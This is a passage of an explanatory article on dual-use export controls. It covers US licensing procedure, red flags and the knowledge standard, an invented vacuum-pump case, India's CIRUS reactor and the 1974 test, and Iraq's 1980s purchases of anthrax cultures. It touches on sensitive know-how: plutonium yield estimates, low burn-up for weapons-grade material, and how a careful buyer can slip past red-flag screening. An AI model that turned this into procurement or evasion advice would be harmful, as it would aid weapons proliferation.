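# How export controls judge what a buyer will do with a dual-use item: nuclear, encryption and biological cases, and controls on AI

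## How an export licence decides what a buyer will do

Export controls are laws that restrict which goods, software and technical knowledge may leave a country, and who may have them. Some controlled items are plainly military. The rest are dual-use, meaning they have civilian uses as well as military or weapons uses. Vacuum pumps, bacterial cultures, encryption programs and computer chips are all dual-use. In the United States, the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) licenses dual-use exports under the Export Administration Regulations (EAR), while the State Department licenses most arms exports.

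Governments license dual-use items because banning them and selling them freely both work badly. A ban would cut off the hospitals, factories and laboratories that buy them for ordinary reasons, and where a comparable item is on sale elsewhere, it would mostly send the order to another supplier. Free sale would supply the few buyers who are building weapons. Licensing lets a government allow a sale to one customer and refuse it to another, but officials have to judge what each customer will do with the goods before they leave. The goods will usually be used in a country where those officials have no power to search, and a customer who plans to misuse them has every reason to lie.

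### Control by item, by end user and by end use

CSET, a policy research centre at Georgetown University, distinguishes three kinds of control in the US rules. One kind, item-based controls, depends on what is being exported. The Commerce Control List describes items by technical specification and gives each entry a code, the Export Control Classification Number (ECCN). The code and the destination determine whether the exporter needs a licence. An item that no entry describes is labelled EAR99 and can usually be exported without a licence.

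End-user controls depend on which person or organisation will finally use the item. The main instrument is the Entity List, which names companies, institutes, individuals and addresses. According to *EAR Part 744*, a set of BIS slides by Tongele, Johnson and colleagues, a listing requires "specific and articulable facts" that the party has taken part in activities contrary to US national security or foreign policy, or poses a significant risk of doing so. Blocking an inspection is one such activity. Officials from Commerce, Defense, Energy, State and, where appropriate, the Treasury decide together who goes on the list.

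End-use controls, which practitioners call catch-all controls, apply to any item and any buyer. An unlisted item needs a licence if the exporter knows of a forbidden end use or end user, or if the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) has told the exporter of one. These controls date from the early 1990s, after Iraq had openly bought much of its weapons equipment abroad. BIS's *§ 744.4 Restrictions on certain chemical and biological weapons end-uses* covers any item subject to the Export Administration Regulations (EAR), including laboratory glassware, if the exporter knows that it will be used to make or stockpile such weapons. This rule applied only to certain countries until BIS's *Amendments Affecting the Country Scope of the Chemical/Biological End-User/End-Use Controls* (2005) extended it to every destination. The parallel nuclear rule still exempts 22 countries, including Japan, Germany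 and the United Kingdom.

Each kind of control has a gap that another partly fills. A buyer can avoid the control list by ordering a pump just below the threshold, and avoid the Entity List by registering a new company. The catch-all control covers both cases, but only if someone on the selling side knows what the buyer plans to do with the item.

### Who agrees the lists

Many entries on national control lists come from informal groups of governments called multilateral regimes. The Nuclear Suppliers Group, whose 48 members include China and Russia, sets guidelines for exporting items with nuclear applications. The Australia Group, which first met in 1985, does the same for chemicals, pathogens, toxins and the equipment for turning them into weapons, and its guidelines include a catch-all clause. The Wassenaar Arrangement covers conventional arms and related dual-use goods. It succeeded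 COCOM, through which Western governments restricted trade with the Soviet bloc during the Cold War. A fourth group, the Missile Technology Control Regime, covers missiles and drones.

The members of these groups agree on what to control, but the groups do not issue licences. Each government writes the lists into its own law and decides its own cases. In the UK government's *UK export control list 2025* (2025), a code letter beneath each entry that comes from a regime identifies that regime, with A for the Australia Group. The dual-use list in the European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2019/2199* (2019) opens with the statement that it implements "internationally agreed dual-use controls".

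Wassenaar members add items by consensus, typically once a year, and a new entry can take up to three years even in favourable conditions, according to *Understanding U.S. Allies’ Current Legal Authority to Implement AI and Semiconductor Export*, by the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank. Russia is a member, so it can block a new entry.

Allies' control lists are therefore much alike, but their rules about users and uses differ. CSIS found that the European Union and its member states have no equivalent of the Entity List and must use sanctions law to restrict a named firm. Japan has an end-user list, but it covers only weapons of mass destruction and certain military uses. Allied end-use rules are also limited to weapons of mass destruction and military applications, with a possible exception in the EU. The United States went further in October 2022,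 when BIS made the production of advanced chips in China a restricted end use. China's 2020 export control law has a catch-all for any use likely to endanger its national security or national interests, and leaves both terms largely undefined. As a result, one government may block an order on end-use grounds that another has no legal power to block.

### An application from start to finish

In the US regulations, the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Part 748* sets out what an applicant must submit, and *Part 750* sets out what officials do with it.

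The exporter first classifies the item by comparing its specification with the control list. An exporter who is unsure can send BIS a proposed code with brochures and technical data, and BIS has 14 days to answer. This step involves no judgment about the customer.

The application must then name every party to the deal. The regulations distinguish the purchaser, who signs the contract; the intermediate consignee, such as a bank or forwarding agent, who takes possession of the goods in transit; the ultimate consignee, who receives them abroad; and the end user. One company may fill several of these roles, but a forwarding agent can never be the end user, so an application that names no other foreign party has not yet identified one.

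An exporter may next need an end-use statement, the buyer's signed declaration of what the item is for and where it will stay. For exports to China, the Chinese Ministry of Commerce must issue the statement for computers of any value, and for most other goods once the licensable part of the order exceeds $50,000. For other destinations, the automatic requirement covers little more than major military equipment and some firearms, and the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) decides case by case whether to ask for a statement for other items. Applications for software or technology are exempt unless BIS decides otherwise. BIS also requires purchase orders with applications for AI chips, and a security plan signed by the end user for high-performance computers going to certain countries.

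The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Supplement No. 3 to Part 748* gives the wording of the standard statement. The buyer chooses from a list of uses (capital equipment, incorporation into a product, resale, re-export, or another use described in full), states the nature of its business, and says how long it has dealt with the exporter. It promises not to pass the goods to anyone if there is reason to believe they will be used contrary to the statement, and acknowledges that a false statement can lead to a fine, imprisonment or exclusion from US exports. The signer must have personal knowledge of the facts and authority over the goods. Officials can later hold the buyer to what it has said. But the statement is weak evidence, because a printed letterhead doesn't prove the signer's identity or the end use, and BIS treats the statement as "only one of the factors" in its decision.

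Officials also screen the parties by comparing names and addresses with the Entity List and other lists, considering how reliable each party is, and reviewing any intelligence the government holds. Checking names against lists can miss companies that a listed party owns. In September 2025 the Bureau of Industry and Security extended its end-user controls to certain affiliates of listed companies, then suspended the change that November. Its *Extension of the Suspension of Expansion of End-User Controls for Affiliates* (2026) prolongs the suspension to 10 January 2027.

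Within nine days of registering an application, BIS must approve it, return it, announce that it intends to refuse it, or refer it to other departments. The Energy Department looks mainly at nuclear items and the Defense Department at national security and regional stability. The State Department covers more, including missiles, sanctions and human rights concerns, such as those raised by crime-control equipment. The departments have 30 days to make a recommendation. A department that wants a refusal must give reasons and cite the law behind them, and one that sends no recommendation in time is treated as having no objection. If the departments disagree, the case can move up through an Operating Committee, an advisory committee of senior officials and a review board, and finally to the President. The whole process must finish within 90 days, though several kinds of delay don't count toward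 the limit.

Officials can make a pre-licence check, a visit or inquiry abroad to find out whether the recipient is genuine and the application is true. If the buyer or its government prevents the check, officials weigh that too. They can also ask the State Department to get an assurance about end use from the buyer's government.

A licence covers only the items, uses and parties in the application. Officials can attach conditions, which the exporter must pass on to the buyer and sometimes have the buyer acknowledge in writing. Licences for goods limit quantity and value. Those for software and technology do not, which makes sense for things that anyone can copy but also removes one of the simplest limits on misuse. Most licences run for four years. If any material fact in the application is false, the licence is void from the day it was issued. The exporter must report a change in the facts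 even after the goods have shipped, and BIS can revoke the licence without notice, halt a shipment or order one already at sea to be unloaded.

After delivery, officials may carry out a post-shipment verification, an inspection to check that the item is where it should be and is being used as the buyer said. They inspect only a small share of what they license. BIS puts a company on its Unverified List when officials cannot complete a check because they cannot find the company, it cannot produce the goods or the resale records, or the host government does not cooperate. As Tongele and colleagues explain, exporters can then no longer use licence exceptions for that customer and must obtain a signed statement in which it declares the end use and agrees to accept a check. If a check still cannot be arranged after a long time, the company can be placed on the Entity List.

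### What counts as evidence of intent

Officials cannot observe a buyer's intent directly in this procedure, so they infer it from the facts around the order. They look at the buyer's business, the quantity and specification it wants, the price and terms it will accept, and the route the goods will take. They also use intelligence, which the exporter normally does not see. The exporter, in turn, knows things that officials do not, such as how the customer talked on the telephone.

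For that reason the regulations make exporters do part of the work. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Supplement No. 3 to Part 732* lists 29 red flags, which are facts about an order that do not fit the stated end use. The oldest include a small bakery ordering several sophisticated lasers and a freight forwarder listed as the final destination. Others involve a customer who offers cash for an expensive machine that buyers normally finance, turns down installation and training, or wants a product without knowing what it can do. Later entries deal with chip factories, supercomputers and rented computing power.

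An exporter who sees no red flag may rely on what the customer says and has no general duty to verify it. An exporter who does see one must inquire, then reassess all the information in light of the answer. The sale can go ahead if the answer explains the red flag. Otherwise, the exporter should drop the deal or submit the facts to BIS, usually in a licence application. A firm cannot protect itself by avoiding information. BIS calls this self-blinding, gives the example of telling sales staff to steer customers away from discussing end use, and usually treats it as an aggravating factor. What one employee knows can count as the firm's knowledge.

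"Knowledge" here has a wider meaning in law than in everyday use. The Bureau of Industry and Security defines it to include certainty or near-certainty, but also "an awareness of a high probability" that a circumstance exists or will occur. Prosecutors and officials can infer that awareness from conscious disregard of known facts or wilful avoidance of them. Lawyers writing for NYU Compliance & Enforcement, a New York University blog, call awareness of a high probability "an equal alternative to actual knowledge". The test is still fairly demanding. The Bureau's *Revised “Knowledge” Definition, Revision of “Red Flags” Guidance and Safe Harbor* (2004) proposed replacing "high probability" with "more likely than not" and adding a reasonable-person standard. The definition in force in August 2026 still used "high probability".

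When the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) sees a risk, it can require a licence even if the exporter does not know of the risk. It does this without a general rule, by sending the company an is-informed letter that specifies which exports need a licence, as it did in June 2026 for two models of the AI company Anthropic. The company can then no longer claim ignorance, and BIS rules require it to stop even goods already in transit until it has a licence.

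### An invented case: vacuum pumps for a fruit-drying plant

Suppose an American manufacturer receives an order for six bellows-sealed scroll vacuum pumps from a buyer in a country outside the Nuclear Suppliers Group. The buyer says it freeze-dries fruit. This does require vacuum pumps, because freeze-drying removes water from frozen food at low pressure, where ice turns straight to vapour. Uranium enrichment plants also need vacuum pumps. A bellows seal is valuable there because it keeps uranium hexafluoride, the corrosive gas these plants process, away from the pump's bearings and the outside air.

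Classifying the pumps is quick. Base's *ECCN 2B233*, an online copy of the US control list entry, gives thresholds that include an inlet flow of 50 cubic metres an hour and a pressure ratio of 2:1, and lists nuclear non-proliferation among the reasons for control. The pumps in this order move 60 cubic metres an hour and meet the rest of the entry, so the manufacturer applies for a licence and the reviewers assess the buyer.

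| Evidence | Would support fruit drying | Would count against it |
|---|---|---|
| Business | Eight years of sales to named food wholesalers | Registered four months ago, at the address of an engineering trader |
| Quantity | Four drying chambers, one pump each, two spares | Sixty pumps for the same four chambers |
| Specification | A standard model, matched to a stated chamber pressure and water load | Special corrosion-resistant surfaces, and no idea of the chamber pressure |
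| Price and terms | Haggling, bank finance, a service contract | Cash above the list price, installation declined |
| Route | Direct to the port nearest the plant | To a freight forwarder in a third country |
| Intelligence | Nothing adverse; a visitor finds chambers and a cold store | The same manager bought for a listed company |

Real orders seldom fit entirely in one column. Suppose the firm is established and wants six standard pumps, but offers cash and gives a forwarder's address. Both are red flags, so the manufacturer asks about them. The buyer replies that local banks do not finance foreign machinery, and that the forwarder is combining the pumps with drying chambers from a German maker. The second answer is good because somebody can check with the German maker that the order exists. The application can then name the forwarder as intermediate consignee and the plant as the destination,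 and officials have little reason to refuse.

An order for sixty pumps is harder to explain. The buyer may claim to be expanding, but an expansion leaves other traces, such as orders for chambers, a larger power supply and contracts for fruit. If none exist, the stated use does not explain the order. An unusual specification can be just as revealing, because a buyer with a hidden purpose still needs equipment that works for it. Base also reproduces another control list entry, for vacuum pumps with an inlet at least 380 millimetres across and a pumping speed of at least 15 cubic metres a second. These are high-vacuum machines, and a request for one from a fruit-drying company would be a red flag in itself.

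The tests are least reliable against a careful buyer. A procurement agent who has read the list of red flags can order six standard pumps through a real food company, pay by bank transfer and accept the service contract. Every fact in the order then supports the stated use and may be true on the day of the application. These facts show that the plant could use the pumps, but not where the pumps will be in two years. For that, officials depend on intelligence about the people involved, a licence condition requiring the pumps to stay at the plant, and a visit to count them.

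The buyer might also ask for pumps of 45 cubic metres an hour. These fall below the threshold in the scroll-pump entry, so if no other entry or listed party triggers a licence requirement, only the catch-all could require a licence. It would apply only if the manufacturer noticed something wrong or BIS notified the manufacturer beforehand. Otherwise, the manufacturer can export the pumps without any official looking at the order.

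## India's CIRUS reactor and the promise of peaceful use, 1954 to 1974

Canada built the CIRUS research reactor for India at Trombay, near Bombay, and the United States supplied its heavy water. India promised both countries that it would use what they supplied only for peaceful purposes. On 18 May 1974 India set off an underground nuclear explosion with plutonium from the reactor and called it peaceful. Both suppliers had already told India that no nuclear explosion could count as peaceful. The test led the main supplier governments to write common export rules that relied much less on the buyer's word.

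### A promise without inspectors

An agreement of 28 April 1956 made the reactor part of Canada's contribution to the Colombo Plan, an aid scheme for Asia. According to the archive entry *CIRUS Reactor* (1956), India provided the site, local labour and materials, while Canada paid the external costs of design, manufacture and supervision and trained the staff. The two governments put off deciding who would supply the fuel. The commentary to a newsreel, *Canada/India Atom Plant*, put the shared cost at £5 million and said India would have "complete control" once the reactor was running.

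The United States agreed in 1956 to provide heavy water, and on 16 March 1960 it signed a contract for 21 tons. The contract's main clause, quoted in a State Department (1970) telegram to the embassy in New Delhi, required India to use the water for "research into and the use of atomic energy for peaceful purposes". Neither Canada nor the United States defined "peaceful" or had the right to send inspectors on its own initiative. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), whose inspectors now check civilian nuclear plants, did not yet exist when Canada signed in 1956.

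The International Atomic Energy Agency existed by February 1960, when Canada agreed to supply up to 100 fuel elements and had a chance to ask for stricter safeguards. The terms were in a secret letter from the Canadian High Commissioner to Prime Minister Nehru. The State Department's *Memorandum of Conversation* (1960) records that Harry Williamson, a Canadian diplomat in Washington, showed the letter to an American official, Robert Winfree, but would not let him keep a copy. India's own atomic energy commission would keep the records and count the fuel once a year. Canada could ask for a joint audit, but the two countries would write the report together. The audit would cover only plutonium from Canadian fuel, and the High Commissioner conceded in the letter that nobody could tell this apart from plutonium made in Indian fuel in the same reactor.

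Winfree said this meant Canada had no safeguards. Williamson privately disliked the terms too, but three days later he defended them. He said Canada could not add safeguards now because the 1956 agreement had contained none. The Canadians also feared that India would otherwise finish the reactor alone, with Indian fuel, and that a breakdown would damage Canada's reputation. Winfree replied that the United States used later contracts to add whatever the first agreement had left out. But six weeks earlier, his own government had sold heavy water for the same reactor without a right to inspect it.

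### How a research reactor makes weapons material

More than 99 per cent of natural uranium is uranium-238, which cannot keep a chain reaction going. The rest is almost all uranium-235, which can if something slows the neutrons down. Ordinary water slows neutrons but absorbs too many of them for natural uranium to work as fuel. Heavy water, in which a heavier form of hydrogen replaces the usual one, absorbs very few. With heavy water, India could run a reactor on uranium from its own mines, without an enrichment plant.

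Some of the neutrons in such a reactor enter uranium-238 atoms, which turn into plutonium-239 over the following days. Plutonium-239 can fuel a bomb, but if it stays in the reactor, part of it absorbs another neutron and becomes plutonium-240, which splits spontaneously and makes a bomb harder to design. An operator who wants weapons-grade plutonium therefore takes the fuel out early, at what engineers call low burn-up, whereas one who wants cheap electricity leaves it in for as long as it gives useful heat. To extract the plutonium, the operator dissolves the fuel and separates the plutonium chemically. This is called reprocessing, and India had a plant for it at Trombay.

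A reactor of this type makes roughly 0.9 grams of plutonium for each megawatt-day of heat it produces. CIRUS had a power of 40 megawatts, so 300 days of operation a year would give 40 × 300 × 0.9 = 10,800 grams, or about 11 kilograms. An American intelligence estimate of August 1972, attached to State Department official Joseph Sisco's memorandum *SRG Meeting on Indian Nuclear Developments* (1972), put India's plutonium at enough for 10 to 12 bombs, with enough for about two more each year.

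Early removal of fuel was the best physical evidence available of a weapons programme, but it was not proof, because a research reactor can have ordinary reasons for frequent fuel changes. In May 1964, The Hindu reports, State Department analysts cited frequent changes of the reactor's fuel core when they concluded that India could begin developing weapons if it chose. They had no evidence that it had begun. In June 1968, Canadian inspectors visiting Trombay found fuel with a burn-up low enough for weapons-grade plutonium, according to Firstpost's *US was wary of India’s nuclear programme even in 1960s* (2022). They thought the reactor could produce up to 12 kilograms a year.

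### Guessing at India's intentions

From then on, Canadian and American officials tried to work out what India meant to do. *The Nixon Administration and the Indian Nuclear Program, 1972-1974* (National Security Archive, 2011) contains documents showing that personal acquaintance was an unreliable guide. James Lorne Gray, a senior Canadian nuclear official, knew the head of India's atomic energy commission, Homi Sethna. After a visit in early 1972, Gray reported that there was "no chance" of a test while Sethna and Prime Minister Indira Gandhi were in office. Other Canadian officials were more worried, because India had stopped providing figures on plutonium production about 18 months earlier. Prime Minister Pierre Trudeau had warned India directly not to use Canadian plutonium in any nuclear device.

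In 1973 John Pinajian, the US Atomic Energy Commission's scientific representative in India, suspected that a nuclear test was coming because the research centre at Trombay kept turning down requests for access. The centre's director was leading the work on the device. Washington did little to follow up Pinajian's suspicion. The August 1972 estimate had put the chance of a test in the next several years at roughly even, though a review after the test argued that the estimate's findings supported odds of 60 to 40. In January 1974 the US embassy judged an early test less likely than in previous years, although Gandhi had approved the final preparations in September 1972, according to the historian George Perkovich.

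It's less clear what India intended when it gave its promise. According to *Savingram from Plimsoll to Department of External Affairs*, R.K. Nehru, a senior Indian official, told the Australian diplomat James Plimsoll that the late Prime Minister Nehru had approved the plutonium plant knowing that its main significance was military. This is one official's recollection, and it concerns an option to build weapons, not a plan. Historians still disagree about why India carried out the 1974 test. *The Imagined Arsenal* reports that some scholars see a strategic design in the whole early programme, while others think that domestic and foreign politics prompted the explosion. A month after the test, the CIA judged in *Prospects for an Indian Nuclear Force* (1974) that India was considering military uses but had not firmly committed itself to a weapons programme. India may not have made its decision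 until many years after 1956, so a supplier at that time could hardly have detected it.

### The dispute over the word "peaceful"

On 16 November 1970, American diplomats gave India's atomic energy commission a written statement, included in Sisco's papers, of how the United States interpreted its contracts. The United States considered the technology of peaceful nuclear explosives indistinguishable from that of weapons, so developing one amounted to developing the other. The statement named CIRUS and specified that using the reactor's plutonium in an explosive for any purpose would not be a peaceful use under the heavy-water contract.

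India did not accept this. According to Firstpost, its officials replied that they did not intend to develop nuclear weapons but were free to use nuclear technology for any peaceful purpose. American lawyers noted in 1972 that Indian representatives had given digging canals and reservoirs as examples. India had taken the same position in the negotiations over the Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968, under which countries without nuclear weapons promise not to acquire them or any other nuclear explosive. *NPT@50*, from the Indian research institute IDSA, explains that India treated peaceful explosions as part of a right to all peaceful uses of nuclear energy. India never signed the treaty, so it was not bound by the treaty's wording.

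Two hours after the explosion, Foreign Secretary Kewal Singh called in the American chargé d'affaires, David Schneider. Schneider (1974) reported in *Telegram 6591 From the Embassy in India to the Department of State* that Singh spoke of mining and earth moving and said India remained absolutely opposed to military uses. Schneider answered that the United States did not believe anyone could distinguish peaceful from military explosions. In another cable that day, *Indian Nuclear Explosion*, Schneider (1974) wrote that if the plutonium came from CIRUS, the United States had a problem with the Indian government, which did not share the American reading of the agreement. But he found "no dissimulation", because Indian officials had said publicly that they were studying peaceful explosions, and Gandhi had mentioned their geological aspects a year earlier.

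Canada shared the American reading. Joseph Cirincione (2006) puts it most bluntly in *Oh Canada!*, writing that India "cheated on its commitments" and now admits that it was testing a weapon design. The suppliers were right about the physics, because a device that moves earth can also destroy a city, and India learned how to build one whatever it called it. India had a stronger case on the text, since one party to a 1960 contract cannot settle its meaning by sending the other a note in 1970. The United States had also treated peaceful explosions as a separate category, and it did so again in July 1974, when it signed a test-ban treaty with the Soviet Union that left them to a separate agreement. Foreign commentators took this as an admission that the distinction was real, and the State Department had to instruct embassies on how to respond in *Telegram 171545 From the Department of State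 to All Diplomatic Posts*.

### What the suppliers changed

Nobody had agreed in advance what would follow a breach. In 1972, the American lawyers found only one serious way to put pressure on India, which was to withhold enriched uranium from the power station at Tarapur, a separate project with American reactors. India might then refuse to pay the $15 million it owed for fuel and $73 million on a loan, and France or the Soviet Union might supply the uranium instead. After the test, Canada suspended nuclear trade with India and later ended it, as a Canadian minister recalled in a debate reproduced on openparliament.ca. The Soviet Union filled the gap. In Washington, the Atomic Energy Commission's *Staff Paper on NSSM 156* (1974) urged the government to challenge India over the heavy water, but only after securing assurances about Tarapur. In June, Secretary of State Henry Kissinger admitted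 to Canada's foreign minister that American safeguards had been "lousy" too, according to the State Department's *Memorandum of Conversation, 'Indian Nuclear Explosion'* (1974). The foreign minister asked what to tell Argentina and Egypt, which also wanted nuclear technology, and Kissinger had no answer.

Seven governments began work on one in London in 1975: Canada, France, Japan, the Soviet Union, the United Kingdom, the United States and West Germany. They became the Nuclear Suppliers Group. France had not signed the Non-Proliferation Treaty but could take part because the group was outside the treaty. Nine days after the test, a French official, Pierre Laurent (1974), in *Confidential Note from Pierre Laurent to the French Foreign Minister*, had already proposed new guarantees on what France sold to India. By 1978 the group had 15 members, and the IAEA published their guidelines.

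The guidelines avoid the undefined term by requiring the buyer's government to give a formal assurance that excludes any use leading to a nuclear explosive device, whatever the device's purpose. India could not have called the 1974 test consistent with that wording.

Supplier countries dealt with the missing right of inspection through a trigger list, so called because exporting anything on it triggers a requirement for IAEA safeguards. The list covers reactors, fuel, heavy water and the main equipment for enrichment and reprocessing. Under safeguards, the operator keeps accounts of its nuclear material, and IAEA inspectors check them against what they count and measure at the plant. A supplier still has to consider who the buyer is, but it depends less on judging the buyer's intentions correctly, because inspectors should find material missing if the buyer later diverts it. Canada and the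 United States had already moved toward requiring inspections in the 1960s. Tarapur and the Canadian power reactor in Rajasthan were under inspection by 1972, so the American lawyers expected any plutonium for a bomb to come from CIRUS.

The suppliers' answer on penalties was their weakest. No penalty is automatic if a buyer explodes a nuclear device or breaks its safeguards agreement, but the suppliers are to consult one another and may agree to stop nuclear exports to it. While they consult, none of them should undercut the others in the way the Soviet Union did after 1974.

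Two more rules limit how far the technology can spread. A buyer may not pass on trigger-list items unless the new recipient gives the same assurances, and for the most sensitive items the original supplier must also consent. Suppliers should also use restraint in deciding whether to sell enrichment and reprocessing technology. Inspectors can watch a reprocessing plant, but its owner still ends up with separated plutonium, which needs relatively little further work to become a bomb. If the owner then expels the inspectors, other governments may have very little time to react.

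Safeguards also depend on how well inspectors can measure. In 1972 Canada's nuclear regulator thought that India could easily divert enough material for a first device and pass it off as scrap or processing losses. Canadian inspectors told the State Department (1974) that they knew of several bundles of fuel that had left the Rajasthan reactor with suspiciously low burn-up. Reactors of that design can be refuelled while running, so it is harder for inspectors to confirm how long each bundle stayed in. The early rules also did not cover plants that a buyer had built for itself. In 1992 the Nuclear Suppliers Group therefore began to require safeguards on all of a buyer's nuclear plants. It also added guidelines for dual-use equipment that year, after discoveries in Iraq.

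### The exemption for India in 2008

India could not meet the 1992 condition without giving up its weapons or opening them to inspection, so most nuclear trade with it stayed blocked. In 2005 and 2006 the United States negotiated a deal to allow that trade. In return, India would separate its civilian plants from its military ones and put the civilian ones under safeguards. Congress amended American law in 2006, but the Nuclear Suppliers Group also had to agree. The group met in August 2008 but did not reach agreement, because Austria, Ireland, New Zealand, Norway and Switzerland objected that the proposed exemption had too few conditions. On 6 September, after three days of intense American diplomacy, the group approved the exemption.

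Cirincione had set out the case against the deal two years earlier. The deal left a third of India's reactors closed to inspectors. Imported fuel would run the power stations and free India's own scarce uranium for bombs, which could raise the number of weapons India was able to make each year from between 6 and 10 to 30. The deal would also reward a country for staying outside the Non-Proliferation Treaty while the United States was using that treaty to restrain Iran. Supporters of the deal wanted a strong partner in Asia and a share of a large reactor market. They also argued that India was not going to disarm in any case, that it had not passed weapons technology to others, and that inspecting two-thirds of its reactors was better than leaving things as they were.

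Inspectors can confirm that imported uranium stays in a civilian reactor, but not that it has no effect on the weapons programme, because imports can free Indian uranium, which inspectors never see, for weapons. The exemption also rested partly on new promises that India would not share sensitive technology and would keep to its voluntary moratorium on testing. The testing promise is easy to check because seismic stations would record an explosion. Canada resumed nuclear trade with India on narrower terms than in 1956. Its exports may go only to Indian facilities under IAEA safeguards, according to Canadian Manufacturing's *Canadian Nuclear Safety Commission finalizes co-operation agreement with India*.

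### Does civilian help lead to weapons programmes?

CIRUS alone cannot show whether civilian nuclear help makes weapons more likely, since India might have built a similar reactor without help a few years later. In *Spreading Temptation*, the political scientist Matthew Fuhrmann (2009) studied more than 2,000 bilateral civilian nuclear cooperation agreements signed between 1950 and 2000. He found that countries receiving help were more likely to start a weapons programme and to end up with a bomb, especially if they also faced security threats. The result held even for help that suppliers regard as harmless, such as training scientists or providing research reactors.

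The effect is relative, and only ten countries have ever built nuclear weapons. The great majority of those 2,000 agreements therefore led to no bomb, and a country whose risk had doubled would still probably never build one.

Wanting weapons could also lead a government to sign civilian agreements, because they bring trained people and equipment under an innocent description. Or dangerous neighbours could explain both, if countries that face them want weapons and also attract help from friendly powers. Suppliers did not screen out such countries very carefully. Fuhrmann's companion study, *Taking a Walk on the Supply Side* (2009), found very little sign that concern about proliferation explained who received help. Statistical controls for threats and alliances reduce the problem, but no data set records what a government secretly wanted when it signed. In *Civilian Nuclear Cooperation and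 the Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons* (2010), Bluth, Kroenig and colleagues debated the findings with Fuhrmann in the journal that had published them.

Nicholas Miller argues the opposite in *Why Nuclear Energy Programs Rarely Lead to Proliferation*. He accepts that a nuclear power programme makes a country technically more able to build a bomb. But the programme also draws foreign attention, which makes a secret weapons effort easier to detect, and the country risks losing foreign supplies for it. Fuhrmann and Miller are partly measuring different things, since Fuhrmann counts agreements of every kind and Miller studies power programmes. India fits both accounts. Tarapur depended on American enriched uranium at the time of the test, which gave Washington its only real leverage. Canada had almost no leverage over CIRUS because the reactor could run on Indian uranium. A research reactor that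 the buyer can fuel for itself may therefore be a riskier export than a much larger power station.

Fuhrmann's result about security threats would have helped a licensing official somewhat, because threats are easier to observe than intentions. But it would not have been enough in this case, because CIRUS started up in 1960, before India's border war with China in 1962 and China's first bomb test in 1964.

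## Germ cultures and machine tools sold to Iraq in the 1980s

The uses Iraq stated for its purchases in the 1980s were unobjectionable, but some of them were false. An American organisation sold live anthrax and other bacteria to Iraqi institutions with the Commerce Department's approval, and at least some of the bacteria went to a biological weapons programme. Matrix Churchill, a British manufacturer, sold Iraq machine tools that officials had licensed for civilian engineering, but Iraq wanted them to make shell fuses and rocket parts.

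Iraq was at war with Iran from 1980 to 1988, and neither the US nor the British government wanted Iran to win. In *How Saddam Happened*, Byrd (2002) read the Senate a Newsweek article reporting that the Reagan administration let Iraq buy many dual-use goods over the protests of sceptics in the Pentagon. Britain's declared policy from 1985 was to supply no lethal equipment to either side, according to Oxford University Press' *The Scott Report*. This policy did not rule out selling goods that were not lethal in themselves.

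### Bacteria from an American collection

The American Type Culture Collection, a non-profit organisation, keeps reference samples of micro-organisms and sells them to laboratories. On 2 May 1986 it invoiced the University of Baghdad $2,813.12 for 58 samples of 24 strains of bacteria. Three of the strains were anthrax, and several others produce botulinum toxin. On 29 September 1988 it sent 33 samples of 11 strains, four of them anthrax, to a customer listed on the invoice as "Technical & Scientific".

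Donald Riegle, who chaired the Senate Banking Committee, made the sales public on 9 February 1994. He was looking for the cause of illnesses among veterans of the 1991 Gulf War. His evidence did not establish that these bacteria were connected to the illnesses, but it did document the exports. *Arming Iraq* (Riegle, 1994) reported that the Commerce Department had approved sales from at least 1985 to 1989, that the samples could reproduce, and that they cost less than $60 each on average. The supplier had no records from before 1985.

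The committee's list of licences, which Byrd reprinted, gives the date, the recipient and the organisms but no stated use, so it is hard to say what the applications declared. Most of the recipients' names suggested teaching, medicine or farming: the Ministry of Higher Education, the State Company for Drug Industries, a serum and vaccine institute, an agriculture and water agency. The Iraq Atomic Energy Commission is also listed, mainly as a recipient of common laboratory bacteria. For at least one of the more dangerous organisms, the collection's catalogue required the buyer to sign a statement accepting the risks of handling it in a laboratory, but this did not show what the laboratory was for.

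The Commerce Department approved the licences, and the list does not show whether it consulted anyone else. The Wisconsin Project, a research group on arms control, examined 771 American licences for dual-use exports to Iraq between 1985 and 1990, worth $1.5 billion. It found that Commerce had approved some sales without the required consultation with the Defense, State or Energy Departments, and that some buyers were organisations that US intelligence had already linked to nuclear weapons and missiles. Another department could stop a sale. According to the Newsweek article, the Pentagon stopped a sale of 1.5 million injectors of atropine, an antidote to nerve gas, that the State Department had approved.

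### The case for the sales

The supplier defended the trade as legal and approved by the government. *Iraqi Bioweapons Made in Virginia* (2003) quotes Nancy Wysocki, a vice president of the collection, as saying that it could never have shipped the samples without Commerce's approval. In 1994 a spokesman had gone further, telling the Guardian that Commerce itself requested the exports after Iraqi officials approached it (Tisdall, 1994, *Iraq 'used US biotoxins in Gulf war'*). The published licensing records support the claim of approval but do not show who started the process.

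Culture collections supply organisms to other laboratories, which use them to diagnose disease, test drugs and make vaccines. Even Riegle conceded that medical researchers may need pathogens. Iraq had a specific use for anthrax because its state company Al Kindi made anthrax vaccine for livestock. An official who looked into the 1986 order would have found that it came from a real university and that Iraq had a veterinary vaccine industry.

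Some later accounts also exaggerated what Iraq received. The Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC), the US public health agency, told Riegle in 1995 that its earlier list had left out a shipment from May 1985. An Iraqi scientist had carried the material home after training for three months at a CDC laboratory. Byrd told the Senate that the samples in the CDC's letter included anthrax, but the attached list does not include it. Most of the material in the missing shipment was non-infectious, and the plague strain could not cause serious disease.

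### What the inspectors found

After the Gulf War, the UN Security Council required Iraq to give up its biological weapons and sent inspectors to check. UNMOVIC, which later took over the inspections, described the purchases in its *Compendium*. The University of Baghdad had ordered bacteria in 1985 and 1986 through the Ministry of Higher Education. The university was a genuine institution, but it was not the end user, because it had placed the orders on behalf of Rehab Taha, a leading scientist in the weapons programme.

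The 1988 customer was probably an import office rather than a laboratory. The Technical and Scientific Materials Import Division (TSMID) was part of Iraq's Ministry of Trade. In January 1986 an Iraqi directive made it the "civilian cover" for the Technical Research Centre, a body under the security services that later housed the biological weapons programme. TSMID formally remained part of the ministry, but its staff belonged to the centre. Riegle's list gives the Ministry of Trade as the recipient of the September 1988 shipment, and the name on the invoice fits, so TSMID almost certainly placed the order.

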